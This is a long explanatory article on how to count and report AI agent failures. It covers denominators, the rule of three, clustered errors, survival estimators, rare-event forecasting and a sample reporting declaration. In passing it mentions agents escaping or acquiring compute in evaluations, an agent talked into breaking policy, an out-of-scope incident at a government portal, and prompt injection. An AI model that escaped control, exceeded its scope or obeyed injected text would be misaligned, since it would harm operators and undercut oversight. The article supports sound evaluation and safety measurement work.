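Sonnet 5 looks safer if more than about 53% of the attacks involve coding. This assumes that each rate stays the same when the mix of attacks changes. It also assumes that the rates are accurate, which is doubtful when so few attacks succeed. Evaluators can standardize for task length in the same way, by grouping tasks according to how long they take a person. Reweighting doesn't help with tasks that only one of the systems has attempted.

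With many task types and lengths, a regression does the same job more economically. Its usual form for counts of failures is

log(expected failures) = log(exposure) + β₀ + β₁ × system + β₂ × task type.

Log(exposure) is called an *offset*. Its coefficient is fixed at one, so doubling the exposure doubles the expected number of failures. e^β₁ is then the ratio of the two systems' failure rates on the same type of task. If the evaluator recorded only whether each run failed, a related model with log(−log(1 − P)) on the left, where P is the probability that the run fails, reproduces the conversion 1 − (1 − p)^n exactly.

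Evaluators can test whether failures rise in proportion to the number of actions by estimating the coefficient instead of fixing it at one. A value well below one suggests that longer runs have fewer failures per action, perhaps because the hazard falls during a run or because the long tasks are easier in other ways. Clustered failures also make the standard error too small, so the analysis should group runs of the same task.

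An evaluator who uses a regression still has to choose a unit of exposure for the offset. Agent A has half of B's failure rate per action but twice B's expected number of failures per task. Adjusting for actions removes from the comparison the harm that A does by taking so many of them. That is appropriate for studying how carefully an agent acts, but misleading for someone choosing which agent to use. Adjusting for the time a task would take a person is usually safer, because the agent can't influence that time.

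### Crashes and crashed vehicles

Researchers who compare automated cars with human drivers have had to solve a similar problem. They express both failure rates per million miles, but a collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles.

Suppose a group of human drivers covers a million miles in total and has three collisions between two cars from the group and one single-car accident. That makes four crashes and seven crashed vehicles. Now suppose an automated fleet drives a million miles among human drivers, exactly as well as they do. It will also have seven crashed vehicles, but typically in seven separate crashes, because the other car in each collision belongs to somebody else, whose miles aren't in the fleet's total. The fleet therefore looks 75% worse than the human drivers if we count crashes, but correctly looks just as safe if we count crashed vehicles.

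The studies that compare Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers therefore count crashed vehicles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* reports that Waymo's crashed-vehicle rate was lower than the human benchmark over 56.7 million miles. Waymo's regularly updated web page, *Safety Impact*, extends the comparison to 220.6 million miles driven without a human at the wheel through March 2026.

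| Outcome, per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the vehicle counted | 0.06 | 1.11 | 95% |

If every injury crash involved two vehicles, a benchmark that counted crashes instead of crashed vehicles would be half as high, at about 1.96, and Waymo's reduction would shrink from 82% to 64%. Many crashes involve only one vehicle, so the real effect would be smaller. Waymo would still look safer with the wrong unit, but a modest advantage might disappear.

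The two airbag rates have the same denominator but measure different risks. A passenger deciding whether to ride in a Waymo may care most about airbags in that car, while a city also has to consider everyone else on the road. For injuries, Waymo counts the worst injury to anyone involved, because counting only its own passengers' injuries could miss harm to people outside the car.

The human benchmark is also standardized. Some streets are more dangerous than others, so Waymo's analysts reweight the human crash rates to match the areas where its cars drive most. The benchmark for injury crashes is 2.03 per million miles in Phoenix and 7.25 in San Francisco. Waymo's rate in San Francisco, 0.70, is 90% below the local benchmark but only 66% below the one for Phoenix. The adjustment doesn't account for some differences, such as the time of day, because the data on human mileage are yearly averages.

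Unreported crashes are another problem. Companies that operate automated cars have to report even slight contact, and in 41% of Waymo's reported collisions the impact changed neither vehicle's speed by as much as one mile per hour. Human drivers often don't report crashes far worse than these. Waymo's benchmark therefore raises the human rate, on the assumption that police never hear about 32% of human injury crashes. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.7 and the reduction 73%.

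The choice of comparison group made little difference when the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), injury claims for Waymo's vehicles were 92% less frequent than for all human drivers and 90% less frequent than for drivers of new cars with modern safety features.

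When mileage isn't available, researchers can compare what share of crashes each type makes up, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for all companies that report driverless crashes. But a type of crash can make up a larger share of one system's crashes even if it happens less often per mile. On Waymo's figures, human drivers covering the same distance would have had 139 front-to-rear collisions with an injury, about 16% of their injury crashes. Waymo had 73, about 46% of its injury crashes. The share is nearly three times as large for Waymo as for human drivers, although the rate per mile is about half.

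## How much testing does a stated rate require?

A test with no failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate but doesn't show that the rate is zero. If each of n independent trajectories fails with probability p, all of them succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. That probability drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so an agent with a higher failure rate would have no failures less than 5% of the time. Under the *rule of three*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore roughly 3/n after n independent units without a failure.

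After 1,000 clean trajectories, the bound is 0.3% per trajectory. The rule is familiar from drug trials, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to safety tests of AI models. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, gives a bound of 0.57%. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate networks, uses the rule to plan its test. Claiming that an agent does damage in fewer than 1% of runs requires a few hundred clean runs per condition.

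A test with no failures does little to distinguish between two low failure rates. An agent that fails on 0.1% of prompts has a 59% chance of getting through 520 prompts without a failure, and an agent that fails half as often has a 77% chance. By Kaur's calculation, such a result should barely change anyone's view of which agent they have.

Planning a test that allows no failures is also risky, because even a good agent may fail once. The table shows how many independent trajectories evaluators need to claim a failure rate below 0.1%, and how often an agent with a true rate of 0.02% would pass.

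| Failures allowed | Trajectories needed | Chance that the agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 75% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 87% |
| 5 | 10,510 | 98% |

The agent fails the smallest test almost half the time, even though its failure rate is one-fifth of the maximum the claim allows. Evaluators have to choose a row of the table before they start testing. If they extend the test whenever a failure occurs, an unsafe agent has more than a 5% chance of passing.

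The rule also assumes that the graders notice every failure. If researchers report no adverse events in a study, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly they looked for them, how many patients they followed and for how long. If graders catch only half of an agent's failures, the bound after 1,000 trajectories with no observed failures doubles to 0.6%.

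Published failure rates of zero often leave n unclear. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares several developers' zero or near-zero results. One from OpenAI concerns repeated runs of a single task, one from Anthropic counts tasks with 30 attempts each, and one from Google counts tasks with between five and 30 attempts. None of these counts can simply serve as n. A 0% reported without a denominator may not even mean zero failures, since four failures in 1,000 runs also round to 0%.

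### From short trajectories to long ones

Suppose the 1,000 clean trajectories had 200 actions each. Treating them as 200,000 separate actions gives a bound of 0.0015% per action. The simple conversion then gives a risk of about 3% for a trajectory of 2,000 actions.

That figure holds only if the hazard after action 200 is no higher than the average before it. No trajectory in the test went past action 200, so an agent that always loses track of its instructions after 500 actions would also have shown no failures.

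Evaluators could instead divide the same 200,000 actions into 100 trajectories of 2,000 actions each. If all 100 are clean, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate per trajectory, without any assumption about how the hazard changes. The result for short trajectories is weaker, because the bound for 200 actions is also 3% unless the evaluators assume a constant hazard. Where possible, they should test agents at the trajectory lengths people will use.

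Using a clean record to predict what will happen over many attempts requires knowing what a failed attempt undoes. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an agent can complete a dangerous task, such as acquiring its own computing resources. Evaluators divide the task into milestones and start the agent just before each one. In these tests, a record is "clean" if the agent never reached the next milestone.

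In one example, an agent failed ten times at each of a task's four milestones. The evaluators want to be 97.5% confident that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the record supports that claim for up to 169 attempts, each a try at one milestone. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the record supports the claim for only ten attempts.

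The gap is so large because 40 failures are compatible with a success rate of almost 9% at each milestone. An agent that starts over after every failure needs four successes in a row, but one that keeps its progress needs only four in total.

Both limits assume that the agent's chance of success never exceeds the chance measured in the test, whatever has happened earlier. A limit on the average isn't enough. If 9% of deployments have a weakness that makes every attempt succeed, and attempts never succeed in the rest, the average success rate is 9% per attempt. But the agent completes a two-milestone task in two attempts in 9% of deployments, compared with 0.8% if attempts were independent.

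### Why actions in one trajectory are not separate evidence

The bound of 0.0015% per action depends on counting each of the 200,000 actions as new evidence. But actions in one trajectory share a task, a set of instructions and an environment. If the first 50 go well, the next 150 probably will too, so they add less information than 150 actions from other trajectories.

Statisticians express this with the *design effect*:

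1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of actions per trajectory and ρ, the *intraclass correlation*, measures how much more alike outcomes are within a trajectory than between trajectories. With m = 200 and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 10.95. Dividing 200,000 by 10.95 leaves the information of about 18,000 independent actions, and the rule of three then gives 0.016% per action, 11 times the original bound. If ρ were 1, the 200,000 actions would be worth only 1,000.

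Evaluators can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures, because there are none that could cluster, so they have to use a value from an earlier test. They can bound the failure rate per action more directly with the identity from the first section. That rate is the share of trajectories that fail, times the average number of failures in those trajectories, divided by the number of actions in each trajectory. Given the bound of 0.3% per trajectory, the rate per action is at most 0.0015% if failing trajectories have one failure each, 0.015% if they have ten and 0.3% if every action in them fails.

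The 3% risk for 2,000-action trajectories still holds under clustering, because it concerns only the first failure. It follows from the bound per trajectory, since 2,000 actions make up ten stretches of 200, each with a risk of at most 0.3%. Putting the corrected 0.016% into the simple conversion would give a risk of more than 25%. This would be a mistake, because the corrected rate per action is higher due to clustering, but the conversion doesn't account for the extra failures falling in the same few trajectories.

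When a test does produce failures, the evaluator can estimate the effect of clustering from the data. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought *clustered standard errors* from the social sciences into the evaluation of language models. For a failure rate r over n actions, the formula amounts to

standard error = (1/n) × √[sum over trajectories of (failures − r × actions)²].

In the sum used to calculate the clustered standard error, a trajectory with three failures enters as one large deviation instead of three small ones. In the invented log from the first section, six of 400 tool calls did damage, three of them in one trajectory. If each trajectory had 20 calls, the clustered standard error is 0.80 percentage points, compared with 0.61 if the calls are treated as independent.

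The correction can be much larger. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which asks the same math questions in several languages, and only 1.10 on another reading test. If the standard error is three times as large, the test needs about nine times as many questions to reach the precision that the ordinary standard error implied.

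Sometimes the right cluster is the task rather than the trajectory. If the 1,000 clean trajectories came from 20 runs on each of 50 tasks, the bound of 0.3% applies only to those 50 tasks. The agent could regularly fail on up to 6% of all similar tasks (3/50) without any of them being in the test. Repeating tasks averages out chance differences between runs, but not the effect of which tasks the evaluators picked. In an example by Miller with questions of widely varying difficulty, asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third, and no number of repetitions can cut it by more than two thirds.

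*Resampling*, or bootstrapping, is an alternative to the formula. The evaluator draws a new set of trajectories at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the failure rate. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results forms a confidence interval. The evaluator must draw whole trajectories, or whole tasks if each task has several runs, because drawing single actions would again treat them as independent. *evalci* (2026), a software library, builds on Miller's work and can treat repeated answers to the same question as a cluster. If the test found no failures, neither clustered errors nor resampling helps, because both give an uncertainty of zero.

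Comparing two agents' failure rates takes far more data than putting an upper bound on one agent's rate. Showing that an agent fails in fewer than 1% of trajectories takes about 300 trajectories with no failures. Under Miller's sample-size formula, having an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 1% and a 0.5% failure rate takes about 4,700 independent trajectories from each agent. Giving both agents the same tasks reduces that number if they tend to fail on the same ones.

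### Runs cut off by a budget

Trajectories also provide different amounts of evidence when their budgets differ. For example, an agent that monitors a server has no natural end to its task, so each run continues until the agent fails or the budget runs out. Suppose evaluators start ten runs. Three fail, at actions 40, 130 and 250. Of the other seven, three reach their budget after 100 actions, two after 200 and two after 400.

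Counting three failures in ten runs gives a risk of 30%, but this again treats censored runs as safe. Leaving out the five runs that stopped after 100 or 200 actions gives 60%, but this ignores the failure-free actions in those runs. The *Kaplan–Meier estimator* uses each run for as long as it lasted. At each failure, it multiplies the previous probability of no failure by the share of ongoing runs that didn't fail.

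| Action | Runs still going | Failures | Share without failure | Probability of no failure so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 130 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 75% |
| 250 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 50% |

The estimated risk over 400 actions is 50%. Its standard error is about 23 percentage points, mainly because only three runs were left at the last failure.

The method assumes that an agent with a budget of 100 actions behaves as it would in the first 100 actions of a longer run. Evaluators who want to pool runs with different budgets should therefore not tell the agent its budget, because the agent might adapt to it.

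Most agents can also finish the task or stop safely. The Kaplan–Meier estimator would treat finished runs as if they had been cut off and could still have failed later. For the earlier agent with a 1% chance of escape and a 4% chance of completion per attempt, it would give a 63% risk of escape within 100 attempts instead of the correct 20%. When a run can end in several ways, evaluators need the *Aalen–Johansen estimator*, which applies the cumulative incidence formula to the observed share of ongoing runs that end in each way at each action.

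According to Bouke, two studies have fitted Kaplan–Meier curves to tens of thousands of agent trajectories from a test of whether agents take a reward too early. Both modeled only that event, so they didn't need to separate competing endings.

### Rates too low to sample

By the rule of three, it takes three million answers with no harmful ones to show that fewer than one answer in a million is harmful. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation doesn't attempt to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000. Yet a popular chatbot gives so many answers that a one-in-a-million failure could happen thousands of times a day.

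Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to forecast such failures from a small test. A single answer to a query is either harmful or not, but the probability of a harmful answer, which they call the query's *elicitation probability*, shows how close the model comes to failing. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each query in the test.
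2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of one in n, which gives a forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

If the line is straight, the exponent of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so the forecast is 10^−2.67 (0.2%) for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 10^−1.78 (1.7%) for the riskiest of 100,000. A test that asked each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have found no failures.

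These forecasts are about the worst query, not the overall failure rate. To estimate the chance of at least one harmful answer, Jones and colleagues simulate n elicitation probabilities from the test results and the fitted line, then combine them with the product formula used for changing hazards. This chance can be high even if no single query is very risky.

The main experiments used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query in 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. They were much more accurate for multiple-choice questions about actions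 such as seeking power, with an average error of five percentage points.

Developers can therefore use the method to learn that a failure is likely to appear at scale, but not to certify a rate. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings. The test and deployment queries came from the same source, although real users may ask things nobody tested.

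Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the forecast can fail even when the source doesn't change. They used it on real prompts marked as toxic to predict how likely a model was to begin its answer with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all 11 models. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, extending the forecast from 250 prompts to only 2,050 made it too low by a factor of about 63.

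One cause is a rare kind of query that the test misses. A kind that makes up 0.3% of traffic has a 5% chance of being absent from 1,000 random queries, and rarer kinds are absent more often. If the model is especially vulnerable to a kind that the test missed, the ten highest scores in the test don't reflect it. Schwarzer and Niekum respond by training the model so that its riskiest results on a large set of tasks fall on the line fitted to a small set. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. The largest model they trained had eight billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have.

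Another line of work reduces the number of samples needed to estimate elicitation probabilities. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use *importance sampling*. They alter a model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how much less likely it is under the original model. A harmful answer that the alteration makes 1,000 times as likely counts as a thousandth of an answer. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and ordinary sampling needed 10 to 20 times as many samples.

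The same study shows why one answer per query is weak evidence. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to several small models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they answered once, always choosing the most likely next word. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%. Harmless rewording could also change a request's elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude, so even a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to others.

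Importance sampling of this kind requires access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that don't reason before answering. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need an altered model. It generates many answers in parallel and shifts effort towards the partial answers that seem to be leading to the rare event. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues note in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) that the field is still young.

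### Searching the likely trajectories

In *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026) look for rare failures in whole agent runs. An agent usually picks each next word at random from the likely candidates, so the same task can lead to many trajectories. Their system, BOA, explores these as a tree. It extends each branch a few words at a time, carries out any tool calls and has another model judge whether the result is safe. It prioritizes branches that look likely to turn unsafe.

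BOA reports a *safety score*, defined as

probability of the safe trajectories within the likelihood budget ÷ probability of all trajectories within the likelihood budget.

The *likelihood budget* is a probability threshold, not a limit on the number of actions. It excludes any trajectory whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the average for its length.

Lin and colleagues tested four open models on 72 tasks from an existing safety benchmark. The highest average scores were 0.53 for Qwen2.5 (32B) and 0.52 for Llama-3.1 (70B). Llama-3.1 (70B) scored 0.88 on tasks that all four models had handled safely when they always chose the most likely next word, so running each task only once had missed a substantial risk. The search averaged two to six minutes per task, depending on the model.

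These scores are not failure rates for ordinary work. Lin and colleagues chose the tasks by how the four models had done on them, and a large share were tasks on which the models disagreed. The quotas they describe add up to 48 tasks, not 72, so the exact mix is unclear. They also describe the reported score as the fraction of *explored* trajectories that were safe. If they didn't weight that fraction by probability, it would make the agents look too dangerous, because BOA concentrates its search where unsafe behavior seems most likely. BOA also counts badly formed tool calls as safe because they have no effect, which creates an error in the other direction.

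The likelihood budget can hide much larger risks. Suppose an agent has ten common trajectories with a probability of 5% each, and 10,000 rare ones that share the other 50%. The average trajectory, weighted by how often it occurs, has a probability of about 2.5%. If the threshold is a hundredth of that, or 0.025%, all the rare trajectories fall below it, since each has a probability of 0.005%. If the common trajectories are safe, the agent gets a perfect score of 1, even if one in 50 of the rare trajectories is unsafe and the agent therefore fails in 1% of its runs.

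The score would be easier to interpret if evaluators also reported the share of total probability that the search covered. If that share is C and the safety score is S, the true probability of an unsafe run lies between C(1 − S) and C(1 − S) + (1 − C). In the example, C is 50% and S is 1, so the agent could fail in between 0% and 50% of its runs. To claim a failure rate below 0.1% from a perfect score, evaluators would have to search trajectories that make up more than 99.9% of the total probability.

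## Which unit suits which decision, and what should a report declare?

The most useful unit is usually what the decision-maker can accept or refuse. A reader can reject an answer, an administrator can forbid a type of action, and a manager can decide against using an agent for a job.

| Decision | Unit | Figure to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to rely on a reply | Answer | Share of the answers given that contain an error |
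| What an agent may do without asking | Action, by type | Failures per action of that type |
| Whether to delegate a job | Trajectory of a stated length | Probability of at least one failure |
| How many support staff to hire, what premium to charge or what limit to set | User-day or deployment-year | Expected number of failures, and the number on a bad day |

A reader usually acts on a whole answer, and a single wrong claim in it can cause harm, so the error rate per answer is usually the right measure. Its denominator should exclude questions the model declined. The error rate per claim is more useful to someone who wants only one date from a long answer.

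A failure rate over all actions is too coarse for setting permissions. Suppose an agent fails on 0.01% of its actions, 1% of its actions are deletions, and every failure is a deletion. The failure rate per deletion is then 1%. An administrator who approves every action has to review 10,000 actions on average to catch one failure. Requiring approval only for deletions reduces that to 100. The administrator still needs to check whole runs for leaks that build up over several steps.

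Someone who delegates a job doesn't know in advance how many actions it will take, so the stated length should include something they do know, such as how long the job would take a person. The acceptable failure rate also depends on whether anyone reviews the work. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard team considers moderate reliability acceptable for a coding assistant whose output people check, but rejects a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures for an agent that works alone.

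Operators, insurers and regulators deal with totals. An insurer needs the expected number of claims in a year, their size and the chance that many customers claim at once. A regulator also has to consider growth in use. If a developer halves the failure rate per task while the number of tasks triples, the public experiences 50% more failures.

### One headline unit or several?

The argument for a single headline unit starts from how failures affect users. If an agent books the wrong ticket, the traveler has one wrong ticket, no matter which of the agent's 40 tool calls caused the error, so the natural unit is the task. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) call a version of this view the "a win is a win" principle and argue against it.

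Reporting many figures also makes selective quotation easier. If a developer compares two equally safe systems on four independent measures, the newer one will score better on at least one 94% of the time. Real measures overlap, which lowers that chance, but the developer can still choose which result to advertise.

Several units are useful because no single rate holds for new run lengths and uses. A failure rate from 150-action runs, whether per trajectory or per action, may be a poor guide to 2,000-action runs. Kirgis and colleagues add that evaluations are meant to predict how an agent will behave in use, so evaluators need to examine the agent's steps as well as the result.

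Their main example supports a narrower conclusion. On simulated airline customer service tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo were about equally likely to succeed in all five runs, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to let a customer talk it into breaking company policy. A count of trajectories with a policy violation would have shown that difference without a change of unit.

The UK's AI Security Institute, which mostly reports the share of attempts that succeed, found something similar in 6,390 runs of hacking tasks. Its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports that one agent refused in 10% of its attempts and another triggered its provider's policy filter in 30%. A pass rate counts these attempts the same way as ones where the agent tried and failed. Both examples are good reasons to count more kinds of failure, but weaker reasons to publish more denominators.

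Publishing more averages doesn't solve the problem of new lengths either, because three averages from short runs are no better guide to long runs than one. Readers need to know how many runs reached each length and how many of those failed. They can then calculate the failure rate for their own mix of tasks, up to the longest length tested.

The argument from outcomes also has a gap, since the right unit depends on whose outcome is being measured. It might be a ticket for the traveler and a day's worth of complaints for the airline. Reporting a single figure prevents selective quotation only if the developer chooses the figure before seeing the results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, describes it as best practice to fix the research approach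 before collecting data.

The best compromise is probably to report one headline rate, chosen before testing, along with the counts behind it. For agents, the best headline rate is usually the share of trajectories with a failure. To convert it to a rate per user-day, a reader needs to know only how many tasks people delegate per day and how correlated failures are across those tasks. To convert a rate per action, the reader would also need to know how long the trajectories are and how failures cluster within them.

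### Bouke's reporting standard

Bouke turns the gaps found in the audit of 102 evaluations into a minimum list of what an evaluation should publish:

- the attempt unit, the budget and whether the agent knows its budget;
- the share of runs that ended in a safe stop or a request for help, separate from failures;
- the share of runs that used up their budget, also separate from failures;
- out-of-scope attempts and out-of-scope effects, as two different counts;
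- step-by-step records, or at least the number of each type of event at each attempt.

The step-by-step record has one row per attempt. Each row records whether the task was possible within the permitted scope, what happened, whether a monitor intervened, whether the agent tried to stop, and whether the test system let it. Attempts to stop need their own field because a log of only how the run ended would not show them. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort a task with a command that didn't work because of a misconfiguration, then tried to give up seven more times.

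For incident reports, Bouke asks whether the task was possible within scope, whether the agent could stop and whether it tried, and what in the environment allowed the harm. The report should also give the number of agents, any channel they shared, and the dates of the event, its detection and its disclosure. An OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on June 18, 2026, which OpenAI detected on August 11 and disclosed on September 24. With delays that long, a count of incidents in the most recent months will be too low.

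The standard requires evaluators to declare their unit but doesn't give them a common one, and Bouke warns that hazards per tool call, per turn and per minute are not numerically comparable. A full declaration also needs to cover repeated failures, severity and how the evaluators chose their tasks. The model behind the standard ends at the first escape, so it doesn't cover repeated failures. The record has no separate field for severity, and the list doesn't include task selection. The standard is new, and Bouke has demonstrated the record format on only one public benchmark.

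### What official guidance requires

Official guidance asks for parts of this, but none of the provisions described here requires evaluators to define an action or count how many an agent took.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science comes close to setting a rule for reporting denominators. It tells evaluators to document the metric, the number of trials per test item and how they combined the trials, because pass@k and an average over trials measure different things. It also asks for confidence intervals or another measure of uncertainty. But its guide doesn't cover agent evaluations or tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, where the unit is hardest to define. The Network says many of the guide's practices apply to agents anyway, and refers readers elsewhere for the rest.

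NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents AI 800-2, a draft from the US standards agency, as preliminary, voluntary guidance for testing both language models and agents. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes provisions on the number of trials per item, results for each item and the release of transcripts. DCOD's *Agents IA : le NIST impose ses premiers standards de sécurité* (2026), a French-language news article, mentions a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens per agent as an example. An evaluator could follow all of these provisions and still publish only the share of runs that succeeded.

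An older NIST document, the AI Risk Management Framework, includes exposure in its definition of reliability. As the Princeton researchers point out, it draws on the standards bodies ISO and IEC, which define a reliable item as one that performs as required "without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". Clock time is a poor unit for agents, but the definition ties reliability to a stated amount of exposure.

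Guidance on reading agents' logs deals with units most directly. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) tell researchers to decide whether to analyze single messages, whole transcripts or patterns across many transcripts, and whether to record a yes or no, a count or a grade. The team includes staff from the AI Security Institute, NIST's AI center and METR.

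Two of their practices could conflict with a good denominator. Their worked example removes incomplete runs before the analysis, which is sensible for runs that crashed, but if the filter also removes runs that hit a limit, the longest runs will be missing. They also suggest letting a grading model stop at the first match to save effort, which makes it impossible to count repeated failures.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets broader requirements. According to the International Network's guide, evaluations under the code must demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes another provision, which requires developers to try to bring out a model's full abilities, for example by adjusting its computing budget, and to match the context in which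 people will use it. A rate per action and a rate per run could each meet these requirements, but nobody can reproduce a rate without knowing what the evaluators counted.

The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules or safeguards. One incident can therefore contain thousands of actions by hundreds of agents, as the intrusion at Hugging Face did. The definition also excludes actions that an attacker told the agent to take, so a successful prompt injection wouldn't count. Bouke's definition of an out-of-scope attempt depends only on what the agent tried to reach. Two organizations that each used a different one of these definitions could publish different numbers of failures from the same logs.

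### Severity beside the unit

Severity describes the failure, so it belongs in the numerator, and the denominator should stay the same for every grade of severity. Kirgis and colleagues contrast a coding agent that fails through a small syntax error with one that deletes a whole branch of a project's code. If both agents fail on 1% of tasks, a success rate shows no difference between them.

A grading rule should be based on a failure's consequences: whether someone can undo the damage, whether it reached anyone besides the user, and whether the agent gained access that it shouldn't have. For each grade, the report can then give the share of trajectories with a failure at or above that grade. This is clearer than an average severity score, which treats the step from grade 1 to grade 2 as equal to the step from grade 3 to grade 4 and can hide one disaster among many minor failures. The Princeton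 researchers likewise want NIST to recommend reporting worst-case outcomes and the distribution of severity.

Severity also affects which figure matters. If staff can repair each failure in ten minutes, the repair time adds up, so the expected number of failures per day is the more useful figure. For a failure that nobody can undo, the probability of at least one over the whole period of use is more informative.

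Developers can grade consequences, but they usually can't decide what is tolerable. Kirgis and colleagues leave that decision to the organizations that deploy agents, since they know their own customers and legal duties. A wrong refund of $50 may be trivial for an airline and serious for a small shop. Publishing the amount of money lost, where there is one, lets each organization set its own limit.

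### A model declaration

Here is an invented declaration for an agent that works with a company's files, like the one in the first section.

| Field | Declaration | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Failure event | The agent changes or deletes a file without permission, and the change takes effect. A model reads every log; people check all the cases it flags and 200 others. | A wrong answer or a blocked request is not a failure here. The 200 extra logs give some idea of how many failures the model misses. |
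| Unit | Headline: one trajectory, from instruction to stop. Also reported: one action, meaning one tool call by the agent or its sub-agents. | Another evaluator can count the same way. |
| Sampling | 2,000 different tasks, picked at random from one month of real requests, with one run each. | The rates apply to this mix of tasks. No task appears twice, so runs of the same task can't cluster. |
| Lengths | 300,000 actions, an average of 150 per trajectory, with a breakdown below. | Long tasks carry more risk than the average suggests. |
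| Budget | 1,000 actions. The agent doesn't know the limit. | The test gives no information about action 1,001 or later. |
| Stopping | 1,800 runs completed the task, 160 handed it back to the user and 40 used up the budget. A failure doesn't end a run. | Even if all 40 cut-off runs would have failed later, the rate would be at most 2.6% per trajectory. |
| Blocked attempts | 90, in 45 trajectories, seven of which also had a failure. | They show what the company's protections prevented. |
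| Repeated failures | 30 failing actions in 12 trajectories: six had one, two had two, two had three, one had five and one had nine. Automatic retries of a call don't count again. | Readers can see the clustering. |
| Severity | The worst damage was fully restorable in eight trajectories, partly restorable in three and permanent in one. | 0.6% of trajectories had any damage, 0.2% had damage that was at least partly permanent, and 0.05% had a file that nobody could restore at all. |
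| 95% interval | 0.31% to 1.05% per trajectory; about 0.002% to 0.018% per action, clustered by trajectory. | Treating the actions as independent would make the second interval less than half as wide. |

The headline rate is 12/2,000, or 0.6% per trajectory. The rate per action is 30/300,000, or 0.01%. If failures were independent at that rate, 1.5% of 150-action trajectories would contain at least one. The observed share is lower because the failed trajectories averaged 2.5 failures each.

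The breakdown by length shows who should not rely on the headline:

| Actions in the trajectory | Trajectories | Total actions | Trajectories with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1,200 | 60,000 | 3 (0.25%) |
| 101–300 | 500 | 90,000 | 3 (0.6%) |
| 301–1,000 | 300 | 150,000 | 6 (2.0%) |

A manager who delegates only long jobs should plan for a failure rate of about 2%, with an interval from 0.7% to 4.3%. This estimate is approximate because a failure can make a run longer, for instance if the agent spends 200 actions trying to restore a file.

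The blocked attempts matter to an administrator considering loosening the permissions. The agent made 120 unauthorized attempts in total, and a quarter of them took effect. If it behaved the same way without the protections, 50 trajectories (2.5%) would have contained a failure instead of 12.

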